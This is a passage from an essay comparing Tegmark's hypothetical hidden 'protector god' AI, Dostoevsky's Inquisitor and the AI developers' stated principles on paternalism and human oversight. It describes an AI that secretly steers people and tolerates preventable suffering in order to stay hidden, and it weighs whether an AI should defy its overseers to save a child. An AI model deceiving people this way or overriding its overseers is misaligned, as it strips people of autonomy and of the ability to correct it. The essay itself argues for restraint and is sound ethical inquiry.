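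To stay hidden, Tegmark's AI has to allow some suffering that it could prevent. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers of the Second World War in the film *The Imitation Game*. They could read German messages about planned submarine attacks, but they prevented only some of the attacks so that the Germans would not realise their code was broken. He also compares the scenario with theodicy. Some believers say that God permits suffering to leave people some freedom, whereas Tegmark's AI permits it because people are happier overall when they feel free.

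Ivan would probably think this AI worse than the God he rejects. Under the free-will defence, people are at least really free. The protector god secretly steers events while giving people a feeling of freedom, as the Inquisitor does when he persuades his subjects that they are free. It also lets children suffer, as Ivan's God does. If it left the girl in the privy so that everyone else could feel in charge of their lives, it would be making a bargain close to the one Alyosha refused, and the others would never know that they owed the feeling to her.

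The codebreakers had a much better excuse than the protector god, which has no enemy. If their enemy had learned that the code was broken, it would have changed the code, and more sailors would have drowned. The god could also have helped the girl without revealing itself, since an old lock breaking would not have convinced anyone that a god exists. Its wish to stay hidden explains only why it allows suffering it could not prevent discreetly.

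Yudkowsky's Fun Theory essays suggest that an AI need not choose between running people's lives and abandoning them. His introduction to the series calls Fun Theory a complete reply to theodicy. He argues that even someone who cares deeply about freedom, responsibility and self-reliance could easily design a better world than this one. People can have difficult and interesting lives without anyone torturing a five-year-old. An AI could let people run their own affairs and make their own mistakes, and still free a child locked in a privy.

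By opening the door, the AI would take away the parents' freedom to lock their daughter out in the frost, which they had no right to do. The harder question is whether the AI can be sure of what it has heard, since a scream might come from a film, or from a feverish child whose mother is holding her. An AI that sends armed police to the wrong house may get somebody killed. It may also have bad values that neither it nor its makers have noticed, in which case people need to be able to stop it. These are good reasons for caution, but they all depend on limitations that Ivan's God does not have. As an AI became more capable and people had better grounds for trusting it, it would lose these excuses and its position would become more like God's. It would still be less to blame than God in one way, since it did not create the girl's parents.

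### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them" and to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a programming error fixed in a way that Claude thinks is a mistake, Claude can say so, but it should then try to fix the error their way. It should also care about people's long-term wellbeing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". The Inquisitor's method is paternalistic and dishonest, so a model that met this standard could not use it. Askell and colleagues admit that Claude might not always live up to the document.

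In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, even when Claude is confident that it is right. Anthropic generally puts this ahead of Claude's other ethical aims for now, because training is imperfect and a model could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views. The Inquisitor is a good example of what worries Anthropic, because he is confident, he means well by his own account, and nobody can correct him. The column *Not About AI* describes his hold on the people of Seville as a "totalitarian grip". Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's lead authors, had warned in his essays on deep atheism that people who distrust everything else may end up wanting control for themselves.

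OpenAI gives a different reason for restraint in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the thinking behind its public description of how its models should behave. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, within the rules of the Model Spec. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", and it says it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom too much to do that. This is almost the reverse of the Inquisitor's offer to decide good and evil for everyone.

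OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed preventing its models from *causing* serious harm among its aims, which is a much smaller task than preventing all harm. OpenAI also wanted its models to fit the needs of users and developers. People don't always ask for what they need, so a model may sometimes have to depart from the literal request. This is sensible when someone has made a slip, but it would be dangerous if the model treated people as if they hardly ever knew what they needed.

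Anthropic's reason for restraint could stop applying. Askell and colleagues tie it to the current period of AI development, so if people could one day verify that a model's values were good, Anthropic would need another reason to keep it from taking charge. OpenAI's reason would apply even to a perfectly reliable model, because that model would still be imposing somebody's idea of the good on everyone else. But OpenAI's reason is weak in the case of the girl in the privy. People disagree about many moral questions, but hardly anyone thinks it might be right to lock a five-year-old in a freezing privy all night, so a company can want its model to call for help without first settling broad moral questions.

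Anthropic's rule is also hardest to defend in a case like hers. Askell and colleagues say that supporting oversight does not mean doing whatever individual users say, so the girl's father could not stop Claude from calling the police simply because he owned the device. But if people with proper authority over the model mistakenly ordered it to stop, it should not work around them, and the girl would stay where she was. The best argument for accepting this is that nobody can yet build a model that overrides people only when it is right. A model willing to defy its overseers for her sake might also defy them when it was badly wrong, and other children could suffer as a result. Ivan would notice that the girl was again suffering so that everyone else could be safe.
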